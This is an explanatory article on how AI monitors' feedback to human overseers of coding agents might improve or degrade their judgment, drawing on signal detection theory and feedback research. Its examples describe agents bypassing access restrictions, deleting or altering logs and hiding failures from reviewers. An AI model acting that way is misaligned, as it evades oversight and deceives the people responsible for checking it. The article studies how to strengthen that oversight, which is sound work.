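# When feedback from AI monitors improves or degrades human overseers' judgment

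## Human overseers, AI monitors and the feedback between them

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. AI systems now do part of this monitoring. An AI monitor that checks another system's work can also check the person reviewing that work and give them feedback on their reviewing. Psychologists have long studied feedback on task performance, which often helps people improve but sometimes makes them do worse.

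Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that works on programming tasks alone by editing files and running commands. A reviewer reads the transcript of each task and either passes it or flags it for investigation. A second AI system checks the same transcripts and sends the reviewer a report at the end of the day comparing their verdicts. One day it reports that the reviewer passed three transcripts in which the agent bypassed an access restriction and flagged one that was harmless. The report may help the reviewer recognize bypassed restrictions in the next day's transcripts, or it may only make the reviewer overly suspicious or inclined to guess what the second system will report.

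An *overseer* is a person whom an organisation has assigned to check an AI system's behaviour or outputs and to intervene when something is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight must be set up deliberately, so someone has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Overseers are usually experts in the subject, such as a radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also describes specialists who train in spotting AI failures.

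The second system is an *AI monitor*, an AI system that assesses cases or decisions. Many monitors assess only other AI systems, but the one in the example also assesses the overseer's decisions and reports back to the overseer.

Psychologists call such a report a *feedback intervention*, meaning information about a person's task performance that an outside source deliberately supplies. The definition excludes much of what people loosely call feedback. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular users of AI, one of whom had caught an AI system citing an article that did not exist. The user said the discovery "snapped me out of it". That user learned something about careless checking, but this was not a feedback intervention because nobody deliberately supplied the information. An alarm that goes off when the AI agent's code fails a test is not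 one either, because it gives information only about the agent, not about the overseer.

### Feedback, advice and correction

An overseer can see a monitor's verdict on a transcript before making a decision, after making it, or not at all. The same verdict, such as "this transcript shows a circumvented restriction", has very different effects in each case.

*Advice* comes before or during the decision. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an AI assistant while they judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. When the assistant showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, raters over-relied on it, meaning they followed it when it was wrong. Showing search results and quoted evidence without a verdict led to more appropriate trust. As the raters gained practice, however, even this evidence stopped helping,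 and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

With *automatic correction*, the AI system's verdict replaces the person's. Jain and colleagues tested a similar method. Their AI rater was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict of their human raters about 80.6%. They then used the AI's rating when its confidence was above a threshold and the human verdict for the other 280 sentences, where the AI was weakest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, and 91.3% when the raters were given evidence from the assistant.

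That is a real gain, and it didn't require any rater to become a better judge. *Feedback*, by contrast, comes after the overseer has decided, and the test is whether the overseer decides better on the next case without a verdict from the monitor. An experiment that leaves the AI's verdicts on the screen while measuring people's accuracy cannot test this, because it measures the person and the advice together.

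If the overseer can reopen a transcript after the monitor's report arrives, the report is both advice about that transcript and feedback for later ones. An overseer who has read many reports may also start to predict the monitor's verdicts. Because the monitor is sometimes wrong, agreement with it is a poor measure of whether feedback has improved the overseer's judgment.

### Sensitivity and criterion

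Signal detection theory provides better measures of whether an overseer's judgment has improved than the number of bad cases caught or the percentage of decisions that are right, both of which can mislead badly. Psychologists first developed the theory to study how people pick out faint sounds and lights. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring in the same way.

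The theory assumes that every case arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Bad cases arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some bad transcripts look innocent and some good ones look odd. The overseer sets a threshold of suspicion and flags every case above it. Two proportions fully describe the results. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad cases that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good cases flagged.

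H and F each depend on both how different good and bad cases look to the overseer and where the overseer sets the threshold between them. The theory separates these two factors.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. On a bell-shaped normal curve centered at zero, z(p) is the point on the horizontal axis with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of zero, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above zero, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

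The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is *sensitivity*, or how well an overseer tells bad cases from good ones. It is the distance between the average bad case and the average good case, in standard deviation units (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). An overseer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell them apart at all. The second measure, c, is the *criterion*, or how much suspicion an overseer needs before flagging a case. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag, a negative c means they are inclined to flag, and a c of 0 means they lean neither way.

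In a numerical version of the example, 20 of 1,000 transcripts are bad. The overseer catches 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good ones, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.05. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, d′ is about 1.90 and c is about 0.70. After receiving the monitor's reports for a month, the overseer reviews another 1,000 transcripts with the same mix. The table shows two possible results.

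| | Before feedback | After: more suspicious | After: better at telling cases apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases caught, of 20 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Good cases flagged, of 980 | 49 | 147 | 49 |
| Hit rate H | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.49 |
| Criterion c | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 94.3% | 84.9% | 94.7% |

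The overseer catches 16 bad transcripts instead of 12 in both outcomes, so a manager who counts only catches would see them as equally successful. But the overseer in the middle column is no better at telling bad transcripts from good ones, and is only flagging more readily. The four extra catches come with 98 more false alarms, or about 25 needless investigations for each extra bad transcript. That may be worthwhile if a missed case is a disaster, but the manager could have achieved it without a monitor by telling the overseer to flag more. Only the overseer in the last column has learned to see a difference that was invisible before.

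The percentage of right decisions can also mislead. With so few bad cases, an overseer who approved every transcript without reading it would be right 98% of the time, which is higher than the percentage in any of the three columns. In a less extreme example from the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, two people with the same d′ of 2.0 score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test only because one of them says "yes" more readily.

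The kind of help a person needs depends on whether the problem is their sensitivity or their criterion. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in the inspectors' criterion, and that remedies aimed at the criterion would fail if declining sensitivity were to blame. They also describe research on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing people were to convict but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent. Feedback could easily affect overseers in the same way, since a report that lists only misses encourages them to flag more.

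AI systems that do the checking show the same split. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with one planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had supposedly been checked, and the researchers varied how elaborate that account was. As the accounts grew more elaborate, the models' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because their criterion shifted, and false alarms on correct work rose from 39% to 60%. Their skill at detecting errors did not decline. They caught almost every error throughout, and d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68.

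The formula for d′ cleanly separates sensitivity from the criterion, c, only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad cases. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread doubtful for some tasks, so a small change in d′ deserves little weight when c has changed a lot. Pass-or-flag decisions cannot test whether the spreads are equal, but graded ratings of suspicion can, which is one reason to ask overseers for both.

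The rarity of bad cases is a bigger problem, because an overseer can seem to improve by chance when there are few to catch. Out of 20 bad cases, an overseer whose true hit rate had stayed at 0.60 would still catch 16 or more about one time in twenty. Measuring the hit rate also requires knowing which cases were bad. Researchers usually get around both problems by planting test cases with known answers among the real ones.

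### Calibration and effect size

Overseers also judge how likely their verdicts are to be right, and they can be good or bad at this regardless of how good the verdicts are. *Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated overseer who is 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts gets about ten of them wrong. An overseer who is poor at telling cases apart can still be well calibrated if their confidence is suitably low.

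Calibration matters because an overseer who is wrong but confident sees no need to ask for a second opinion. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversee a coding agent that sometimes handed over code with a defect the available tests did not reveal. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which people failed to fix the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Feedback that left d′ unchanged could still be useful if it taught such overseers when to doubt themselves.

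Studies of feedback measure anything from exam marks to factory output. To put the results on one scale, researchers use the *effect size d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. If people who receive feedback average 75 points on a test, people who receive none average 70, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores are also normally distributed, about 69% of the feedback group would score above the other group's average. A negative d means that the feedback group did worse. This d is different from d′, which measures how well one person tells two kinds of case apart.

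### Why the question arises now

Generative AI systems produce work far faster than people can check it, which is why, according to Chen and colleagues, organisations have turned to AI systems to check other AI systems. The gap is even wider for agents. Older oversight schemes include a person "in the loop" who approves each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. That leaves a person "on the loop", who watches and steps in to handle exceptions.

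OpenAI runs a monitor on its own coding agents. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of the agents' transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one transcript in ten thousand, triggered alerts of moderate severity and went to human teams for review. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by staff.

When people see such a small share of the work, each of their judgments matters more, but they have few ways to find out how good those judgments are. An overseer who wrongly passes a transcript may never learn of the mistake. Gaube and colleagues list missing feedback loops among the causes of deskilling, the gradual loss of expertise in people who rely on AI. They also say that feedback on past outcomes helps overseers interpret what they see. A monitor that has already produced a verdict on every case could supply such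 feedback at almost no extra cost, which gives companies a clear reason to turn it on, whether or not the overseers welcome it.

Hardly any studies have given some overseers reports from an AI monitor and others none, then compared their sensitivity, criterion and calibration on fresh cases. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes close. Participants worked through two rounds of three programming tasks. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed its tests. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed. Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They checked beyond the compulsory tests about nine times in ten in both rounds, but were more likely to recognise the defect in the second.

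This is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. Every participant saw the results, so the study cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of an hour's practice. One participant recalled thinking, after a failure, that "there might be a trap in the questions", and checking harder as a result. That sounds at least as much like a shift in the criterion as like a better ability to detect defects, and the rise in hits cannot distinguish the two without data on false alarms. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 on the tasks with silent defects, and the researchers found no evidence that it had become better calibrated. The feedback also consisted of results against a known standard, and no AI monitor took part.

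Most of the evidence on this question therefore comes from other settings, where supervisors or teachers told employees and students how they had done, or machines reviewed professionals' decisions afterward.

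## Theory and experiments on where feedback directs attention

In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi report that feedback raised performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of the 607 comparisons they pooled. Positive and negative feedback had similar effects. Kluger and DeNisi tried to explain these results by what people think about after reading feedback. *Task-focused feedback* directs their attention to the case, the error or the method, while *self-focused feedback* directs it to their own ability, standing or worth. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that self-focused feedback would be more likely to do harm.

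### Feedback intervention theory

Their explanation, *feedback intervention theory*, begins with a comparison. People hold what they learn about their performance against a goal or standard, and a gap between the two prompts them to act. Suppose an overseer wants to catch nine in ten bad transcripts, and a monitor reports that they caught six in ten. The overseer can close the gap in four ways:

- work harder, or read the transcripts differently;
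- change the standard, by deciding that six in ten is respectable;
- reject the feedback, by deciding that the monitor is wrong about the rest;
- give up the goal and go through the motions.

All four responses close the gap, but only the first, effort, can improve the overseer's judgment. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), a review of research on feedback in schools, quotes Kluger and DeNisi as saying that people choose effort when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they believe they will succeed.

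A report can also show that the overseer did better than the standard. The further above a standard people perform, the more pleased they are and the more they think about things other than the task. They also think more about the task as the gap grows in either direction. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that these two reactions together may explain why neither praise nor criticism is reliably more effective than the other.

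People hold many standards at once and can't attend to all of them. Only the gaps they notice between their performance and a standard affect what they do, so feedback can change behaviour just by changing which gap they notice. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the longer paper that introduced the theory, Kluger and DeNisi arrange the possible targets of attention in a hierarchy. The bottom level is *task learning*, the details of how to do the work. An overseer focused here might wonder how to tell a routine file deletion from a suspicious one. The middle level is *task motivation*, where the overseer considers whether they are catching enough bad cases and should try harder. The top level is *meta-task processes*, which include thoughts about the self, such as whether the overseer is any good at the job or what their manager will think. On Kluger and DeNisi's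 account, feedback becomes less effective as attention moves up toward the self.

Thinking about oneself takes up mental capacity that a hard task needs, and it provokes emotions that interfere with the task. An overseer following an agent through two hundred commands has to remember the tenth to make sense of the ninetieth. Worrying about yesterday's score leaves them less capacity to do this. A simple or well-practised task leaves capacity to spare, so the same worry may do no harm and may even motivate the overseer.

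Kluger and DeNisi compare this to *social facilitation*, the finding that an audience improves people's performance on easy tasks and harms it on hard ones. They describe an experiment in which participants saw three lights and had to touch the one farthest from the other two. When an experimenter sat beside them, participants moved their hand to the light faster. They also took slightly longer to decide which light to touch, but this difference was not statistically significant. Being watched may therefore speed up the easy part of a job without helping the hard part, which for overseers is the judgment.

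If this is right, feedback that draws attention to the self does the most harm when overseers are new or transcripts are difficult. Kluger and DeNisi note that the people who most need feedback probably gain the least from the usual kind.

A weakness of the theory is that researchers seldom observe where attention goes. Kluger and DeNisi inferred it from the message, assuming that praise and destructive criticism are likely to make people think about themselves. Their pooled results fit that assumption. But when feedback does harm, anyone can say afterward that it must have drawn attention to the self, and a theory used this way would be very hard to refute. Kluger and DeNisi also admit that they have no good account of task types. They could not say, for example, which features make feedback on playing tennis work differently from feedback on managing employees.

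### Four levels of feedback

Hattie and Timperley sort feedback into four levels by what the message is about, while Kluger and DeNisi use three. The table pairs Hattie and Timperley's classroom examples, slightly shortened, with messages an AI monitor might send.

| Level | Classroom example | Possible message to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Include more about the Treaty of Versailles. | You missed the deleted log file in case 14. |
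| Process | Edit your descriptive words so that the reader catches the nuances. | Compare the agent's summary with its command history before you pass a transcript. |
| Self-regulation | You know the features of a good opening; check that your first paragraph has them. | You were certain about three of the four cases you missed. Look for contrary evidence before you rate yourself certain. |
| Self | You are a great student. | You are an excellent reviewer. |

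Hattie and Timperley consider feedback at the self level the least effective because it contains almost nothing a person could use. They rate process and self-regulation feedback highly. They think task feedback can also be powerful if people use it to improve their methods, but that this happens too rarely.

The two schemes agree about flattery and differ less than they seem to about the third row of the table, a message about an overseer's misplaced certainty. Hattie and Timperley would count this message among the most useful kinds because it gives the overseer a way to check their own work. It might seem risky on Kluger and DeNisi's hierarchy because it is about the overseer. But Kluger and DeNisi care about where attention ends up, and a message can mention the person and still direct their attention back to the transcript.

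Task feedback can also draw attention away from the task. "You missed the deleted log file" is task feedback by its content, but an overseer who reads the fourth such message in a week may well stop thinking about log files and start thinking about their job. Hattie and Timperley sort messages by their wording, which is much easier for a designer but less reliable for predicting what the overseer will think about.

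Neither scheme supports the rule that more detail is better. Hattie and Timperley describe an experiment in which pupils learned to rotate an on-screen "turtle" by typing commands in the programming language LOGO. Very specific feedback on every attempt encouraged trial and error, and pupils came up with better strategies when they received less of this feedback. In another experiment, students answered multiple-choice questions about reading passages. Those who then saw only the correct answer did better on later work than those who also received explanations of why the other options were wrong. A further study found that students improved only on the questions they had received feedback on. This last result is a concern for anyone designing reports for overseers, because overseers will not see the same case again.

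According to research cited in Hattie and Timperley's review, feedback corrects the most when people were sure of a wrong answer, because they spend longer working out what went wrong, while people who were unsure and wrong largely ignore it. Feedback should therefore be most likely to correct errors like the confidently missed defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Hattie and Timperley based their levels on a review of other people's studies, most of which were not designed to compare levels. A series of experiments in Israeli schools in the 1980s compared them directly.

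### Comments, grades and praise

Ruth Butler, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used a distinction much like the one between task and self. People are *task-involved* when they want to master the work, and *ego-involved* when they want to show high ability or hide low ability. Butler hypothesized that individual comments make pupils task-involved, and that grades ranking them against each other make them ego-involved.

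*Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades* (Butler and Nisan, 1986) reported an early test of where feedback directs attention. In the study, 261 sixth-graders from nine classes worked on two interesting tasks over three sessions and received comments, grades or no feedback. Among pupils who received grades, 27% attributed their effort to wanting to avoid a poor result, compared with 9% of those who received comments. Nearly four in five of the graded pupils said they would have preferred comments.

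The following year Butler added praise as a separate condition in *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (1987). Praise affected pupils in much the same way as grades did. This counts against the common view that positive feedback is safe, and Butler argued that it also contradicted cognitive evaluation theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of motivation. In *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation* (1989), Ryan and Deci called the data very interesting and mainly disputed Butler's explanation, replying that Butler had misportrayed their theory and overlooked relevant studies.

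The most important experiment for overseers is *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler, 1988) because it included a group that received both grades and comments. Butler predicted that a personal comment would not make up for whatever harm a grade did, though many teachers assumed it would.

The participants were 132 fifth- and sixth-graders, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter. One task was to build words from a set of letters, and the other was to think of ideas, such as unusual uses for an object. Two days after the first session, the students got their work back with feedback and did new tasks, expecting the same kind of feedback. They received it three hours later, then did a last set of tasks that they knew nobody would evaluate.

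Each comment was a single sentence in a fixed form. For example, a pupil might read that they had thought of quite a few correct words and that "maybe it is possible to think of more long words". Grades ranged from 40 to 99 and followed a bell curve, and the experimenters told pupils that the grade showed how they had done compared with the rest of the class.

The table gives average scores in the first and last sessions, with high and low achievers combined. The tasks in those two sessions were equally difficult.

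| Feedback | Word task, first | Word task, last | Ideas task, first | Ideas task, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 14.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| Grades | 14.8 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Grades and comments | 14.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 12.1 |

Pupils who received only comments improved on both tasks, and the other two groups got worse. The most important result is that pupils who received both comments and grades did badly (bottom row). The difference between comments and grades would prove little about attention by itself, because the comments also suggested what to do next. But the combined group received the same suggestions. Something about the grade stopped them from using the comments, as one would expect if it had drawn their attention to their standing in the class.

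Butler expected the group that received both a grade and a helpful comment to match the group that received grades alone, but it scored well below that group on the word task. The distinction between task and ego involvement doesn't explain why adding a helpful comment to a grade would lower performance.

Grades did not harm everyone's performance immediately. In the middle session, high achievers who had received grades, and expected more, scored 25.0 on the word task, almost the same as the 25.4 of high achievers who had received comments. They fell far behind only in the last session, when no further grade was to come, scoring 16.5 against 24.3. On the ideas task, they were already behind in the middle session. A ranking may sustain good performers' routine work as long as it continues. If overseers respond in the same way, their scores while the monitor is on are a poor guide to how they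 would judge without it.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Butler assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback, only four per group, but analysed the pupils as if she had assigned them individually. A difference between classes could therefore be mistaken for an effect of feedback. The experiment also had no group without feedback, so some of the decline after grades may have been boredom. Still, in an essay-writing experiment with 464 college students, detailed feedback also worked best without a grade or praise.

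Applying the result to oversight raises another problem. Butler scored pupils on how many words and ideas they produced, with extra credit for long words and original ideas, and most of the comments urged them to produce more. The equivalent for an overseer would be a suggestion to flag more transcripts, but more flags, unlike more words, may reflect only a lower threshold for flagging.

### Praise for intelligence and praise for effort

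Butler's work suggests that praise can draw attention to the self. Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, asked whether it matters what the praise is for. In six studies, they gave fifth-graders a set of fairly easy puzzles and told them they had done very well, adding for some that they must be smart at these problems and for others that they must have worked hard. The children then did badly on a harder set before working on another of the easier kind.

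The two remarks differ by a few words, but Mueller and Dweck report large differences in what followed. Children praised for intelligence cared more about looking good and less about learning. After the failure, they enjoyed the puzzles less, gave up sooner, performed worse and more often blamed a lack of ability. According to *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, they also preferred easy problems to ones they would learn from. When offered a choice between finding out how other children had scored and learning new strategies, they chose the scores, while children praised for effort chose the strategies.

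Researchers now usually distinguish *person praise* from *process praise*. Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) define person praise as praise for ability or other stable traits, and process praise as praise for things people can control, such as effort and good strategies. In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (2020), Corpus and Good explain why person praise might backfire only later, after a failure. A child who has learned that success means being smart may conclude that failure means being stupid. They add that generic wording such as "You are good at math" makes this worse because it describes a lasting trait, unlike praise for one piece of work.

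The evidence for this account has become weaker. Li and Bates repeated the experiment in China, in three studies with 624 children aged 10 to 12. According to their abstract, as quoted by the education writer David Didau, praise for intelligence "failed to harm cognitive performance". They also found no link between children's school grades and their beliefs about whether ability can change. Another experiment, with 108 students in vocational education, used a design close to the original and included a group praised for neither intelligence nor effort. Students praised for intelligence reacted to setbacks in the same way as those praised for effort, both in the goals they chose and in how they performed.

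Defenders of the original work question the replications. The Progress Focused blog post *Growth mindset debunked* (2020) points out that Mueller and Dweck found the drop in performance in four separate studies. It argues that researchers who repeat an experiment often give themselves too much freedom in designing and analysing it, and may have an interest in seeing it fail. Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching "Growth Mindsets" to Motivate Students* also mentions methodological questions on both sides.

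The objection about freedom in analysis applies equally to the original studies, and pointing to a motive does not identify an error. The failure with vocational students is also more relevant here, because adults learning a trade have more in common with overseers than ten-year-olds do. A single remark about someone's intelligence probably harms their performance less than Mueller and Dweck's results suggest, and it may not harm it at all. Butler's finding about ranked grades does not depend on their results, so this doubt does not affect it.

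Praise for effort would not be a safe choice for a monitor even if the original result were solid. Hattie and Timperley cite evidence that such praise is believable early on, when people have to try hard to succeed, and becomes less believable as they gain skill. They also describe studies in which older students took praise for success as a sign that the teacher thought little of their ability. If a monitor praised an experienced overseer for working hard on an easy batch, the overseer could reasonably draw the same conclusion.

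### Messages to an overseer

Almost everyone in these experiments was a pupil or a student. They solved puzzles, built words or wrote essays, so the mistakes were their own. An overseer looks for someone else's mistakes, most of the time there are none to find, and the agent's account of its work may be misleading. Feedback can therefore direct an overseer's attention to things that neither theory considered. An overseer reading a report may start to think about how this agent tends to hide its failures, which is useful, or about which flags the monitor tends to approve, which is not. Neither Butler nor Mueller and Dweck measured sensitivity, criterion or calibration, and their experiments lasted days at most. Their work does offer a way to predict how a message might misdirect attention.

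"You missed the deleted log file in case 14" does well by these standards because it names a case and an error, so the overseer can check the transcript to see whether the monitor is right. But the overseer might learn only to look for deleted logs in every transcript, and still miss an agent that altered a log without deleting it. A better message would add the evidence of the deletion, for instance that the file appears in an early directory listing but not in a later one. That teaches a method the overseer can use on other cases, although Hattie and Timperley's evidence on over-elaborate feedback is a reason to keep the addition to one sentence.

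The message "Your accuracy is in the bottom fifth" is similar to the grade that Butler gave, but worse in one respect. One overseer in five has to receive it however good the whole group is, and an overseer who improves will stay in the bottom fifth if colleagues improve as much. Because working harder may not change the ranking, the other three responses become more attractive: dismissing the monitor, ceasing to care or, if the monitor's verdicts are what count as accurate, trying to guess them. Managers may have good reasons to know who is in the bottom fifth, such as deciding whom to train, but they can know this without putting the ranking in the daily report, where it could cancel the benefit of the notes on individual cases if Butler's result carries over.

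However, a ranking might well make people more diligent at simple, familiar work, such as confirming that an agent ran the required tests. Kluger and DeNisi's theory and the scores of Butler's high achievers on the word task are both consistent with this effect, though organisations have little need for human overseers on work that simple.

"You are an excellent reviewer" is generic person praise of the kind that Corpus and Good warn about. It is pleasant to read but contains nothing the overseer can use. Given the failed replications, it would be wrong to predict that it will damage the next day's reviewing. If it has any effect, it may be on which cases overseers choose, since people with a reputation to protect have a reason to avoid transcripts they might get wrong. An organisation that lets overseers pick their own cases could easily check for this.

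A bare accuracy score, such as "You were right on 94% of cases yesterday," is harder to classify. It mentions neither colleagues nor talent, and Hattie and Timperley count information about whether work is correct as task feedback. But it doesn't identify any cases the overseer could review. On Kluger and DeNisi's account, its effect depends on what the overseer compares it with, which the message doesn't specify. An overseer who compares 94% with last week's 91% may feel encouraged to keep going. If the overseer has heard that a colleague got 97%, the score is in effect a ranking.

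Butler's experiments can't settle the matter, because the pupils in the 1988 study knew that their grades ranked them. According to an article in Kappan, a magazine for educators, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom proposed that an "A" should instead mean mastery of a subject, which up to 95% of a class could achieve under the right conditions. Bloom wanted teachers to accompany these grades with comments on what each student still had to learn. An AI monitor could similarly report an overseer's hits and false alarms against a target fixed in advance. Kluger and DeNisi recommend tying feedback to goals that people already have, because this is likely to keep their attention on the task. They also warn that without clear goals, people may pursue ones that nobody intended. An overseer might, for example, pursue a high accuracy score by passing almost everything.

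## Meta-analyses of whether feedback improves performance

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. Researchers have done this for feedback in laboratories, schools and hospitals. The average effects are positive, but results vary so much between studies that an average does little to predict how a particular feedback scheme will affect performance. Comparing groups of studies can suggest why some schemes work better than others, though less reliably than an experiment could.

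### Kluger and DeNisi's 607 effects

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, by Kluger and DeNisi, includes only studies that had a group that received only feedback, a comparison group that received none, a measure of performance, at least ten participants and enough statistics to calculate an effect size. The 131 studies that qualified had 12,652 participants. Many reported several results, giving 607 effects and 23,663 observations in total.

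Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations (d = 0.41). If scores are normally distributed, about 66% of the people who received feedback did better than the average person who received none. But more than a third of the effects were negative.

Even if feedback always helped, some results would be negative because the groups being compared differ slightly by chance. This sampling error is larger in small studies, and the effects in this collection rest on an average of about 39 observations each. In a study of that size, with half the people in each group, a true effect of 0.41 would come out negative about one time in ten. This figure is rough because the studies varied in size, but the actual proportion of negative effects was more than three times as high. Kluger and DeNisi also calculated that sampling error explained little of the variation in effects, so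 feedback did make some people perform worse.

They then excluded some of the effects and used the remaining 470 to compare different kinds of feedback and task. The average fell slightly to 0.38, the figure many later authors quote, and 32% of the effects were still negative. The table shows the comparisons that matter most for oversight. Each number is the average effect of feedback compared with no feedback, so 0.09 for praise means people who received feedback containing praise did slightly better than people who received none.

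| Comparison | Average d | Average d | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Most complex: 0.03 | Simplest: 0.55 | Approached the threshold |
| Threat to self-esteem | High: 0.08 | Low: 0.47 | Met it |
| Praise | Included: 0.09 | Not included: 0.34 | Met it |
| Discouraging message | Yes: −0.14 | No: 0.33 | Met it |
| Correct solution | Given: 0.43 | Not given: 0.25 | Met it |
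| Change since last time | Given: 0.55 | Not given: 0.28 | Met it |
| Delivery by computer | Yes: 0.41 | No: 0.23 | Approached the threshold |

Most of these results fit the theory that feedback works less well as attention moves from the task to the self. Feedback had smaller effects when it included praise, discouragement or threats to self-esteem, and only discouraging messages lowered performance on average. Effects were larger when feedback told people the correct solution or how their performance had changed. An AI monitor could easily supply both, for example by showing an overseer the command that deleted a log file and reporting that they caught seven of ten planted test cases this week, up from five of ten last week.

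The result for complexity is less encouraging, because feedback made almost no difference on average for complex tasks, and reading an AI agent's transcript for subtle misbehaviour is surely closer to the complex end. The gap between complex and simple tasks is the largest in the table, but it only approached significance, while the much smaller gap for correct solutions met the threshold. This can happen because significance also depends on how many effects there are and how widely they vary. Setting goals alongside feedback also seemed to help, but that result too only approached significance.

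The results for computer-delivered feedback deserve little weight as evidence about AI monitors, even though they look like the closest comparison. In studies published before 1996, the computer typically displayed a score or an answer. It may have worked better than a person because nobody feels judged by such a machine, which would fit the theory. An overseer whose monitor also reports to their manager has much more reason to feel judged.

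A more general problem is that the features in the table tended to occur together. If researchers who praised people also gave them harder tasks, for example, praise would look bad even if only the difficulty mattered. Nobody randomly assigned studies to use praise or avoid it. For the same reason, the benefits in the table can't simply be added together. Feedback from a computer that reports both the correct solution and the change since last week will not necessarily produce the sum of the gains associated with each.

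Only six of the effects in Kluger and DeNisi's collection concerned feedback on how people did the task, which is the kind Hattie and Timperley recommend most. For an overseer, this might be advice to compare an agent's summary with its command history. The collection is therefore much better evidence about what to leave out of an overseer's report than about how to teach a method.

### Feedback to students

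More evidence on informative feedback comes from education. Hattie and Timperley had put the average effect of feedback on students at 0.79 by averaging the results of earlier meta-analyses, a method that can count the same study more than once. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) went back to the original studies, removed the duplicates and gave more weight to the more precise results. They pooled 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants.

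The average effect was initially 0.55 standard deviations, and 17% of effects were negative. Some of the positive effects were implausibly large. A few exceeded five standard deviations. These came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how its author had calculated them. After they removed 35 extreme values, the average was 0.48.

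That is close to Kluger and DeNisi's result but does not independently confirm it. Wisniewski and colleagues found their studies through 32 earlier meta-analyses, including Kluger and DeNisi's, and half of the effects date from 1985 or before. They also accepted studies that tested students before and after feedback without a comparison group. The average effect was 0.63 in those studies and 0.42 in controlled ones. Students usually improve with practice, and in a before-and-after study that improvement is included in the measured effect of feedback. This may help explain why so few of the effects in education were negative.

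Journals are more likely to accept a study that finds an effect, so the published record can exaggerate how well something works. This *publication bias* affects doctoral dissertations less because students usually submit them whatever the result. The average effect was 0.49 in journal articles but 0.36 in dissertations. Small studies with unusually large effects were also over-represented in the journals but not in the dissertations, which is a typical sign of the bias.

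The differences between kinds of feedback were larger. Rewards and punishments, which tell students little about their work, had an average effect of 0.24. *Corrective feedback*, which typically says whether an answer is right and gives the correct one, averaged 0.46. *High-information feedback*, which also covers how students manage their attention, emotions or motivation as they learn, averaged 0.99. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that students benefit greatly when they understand why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

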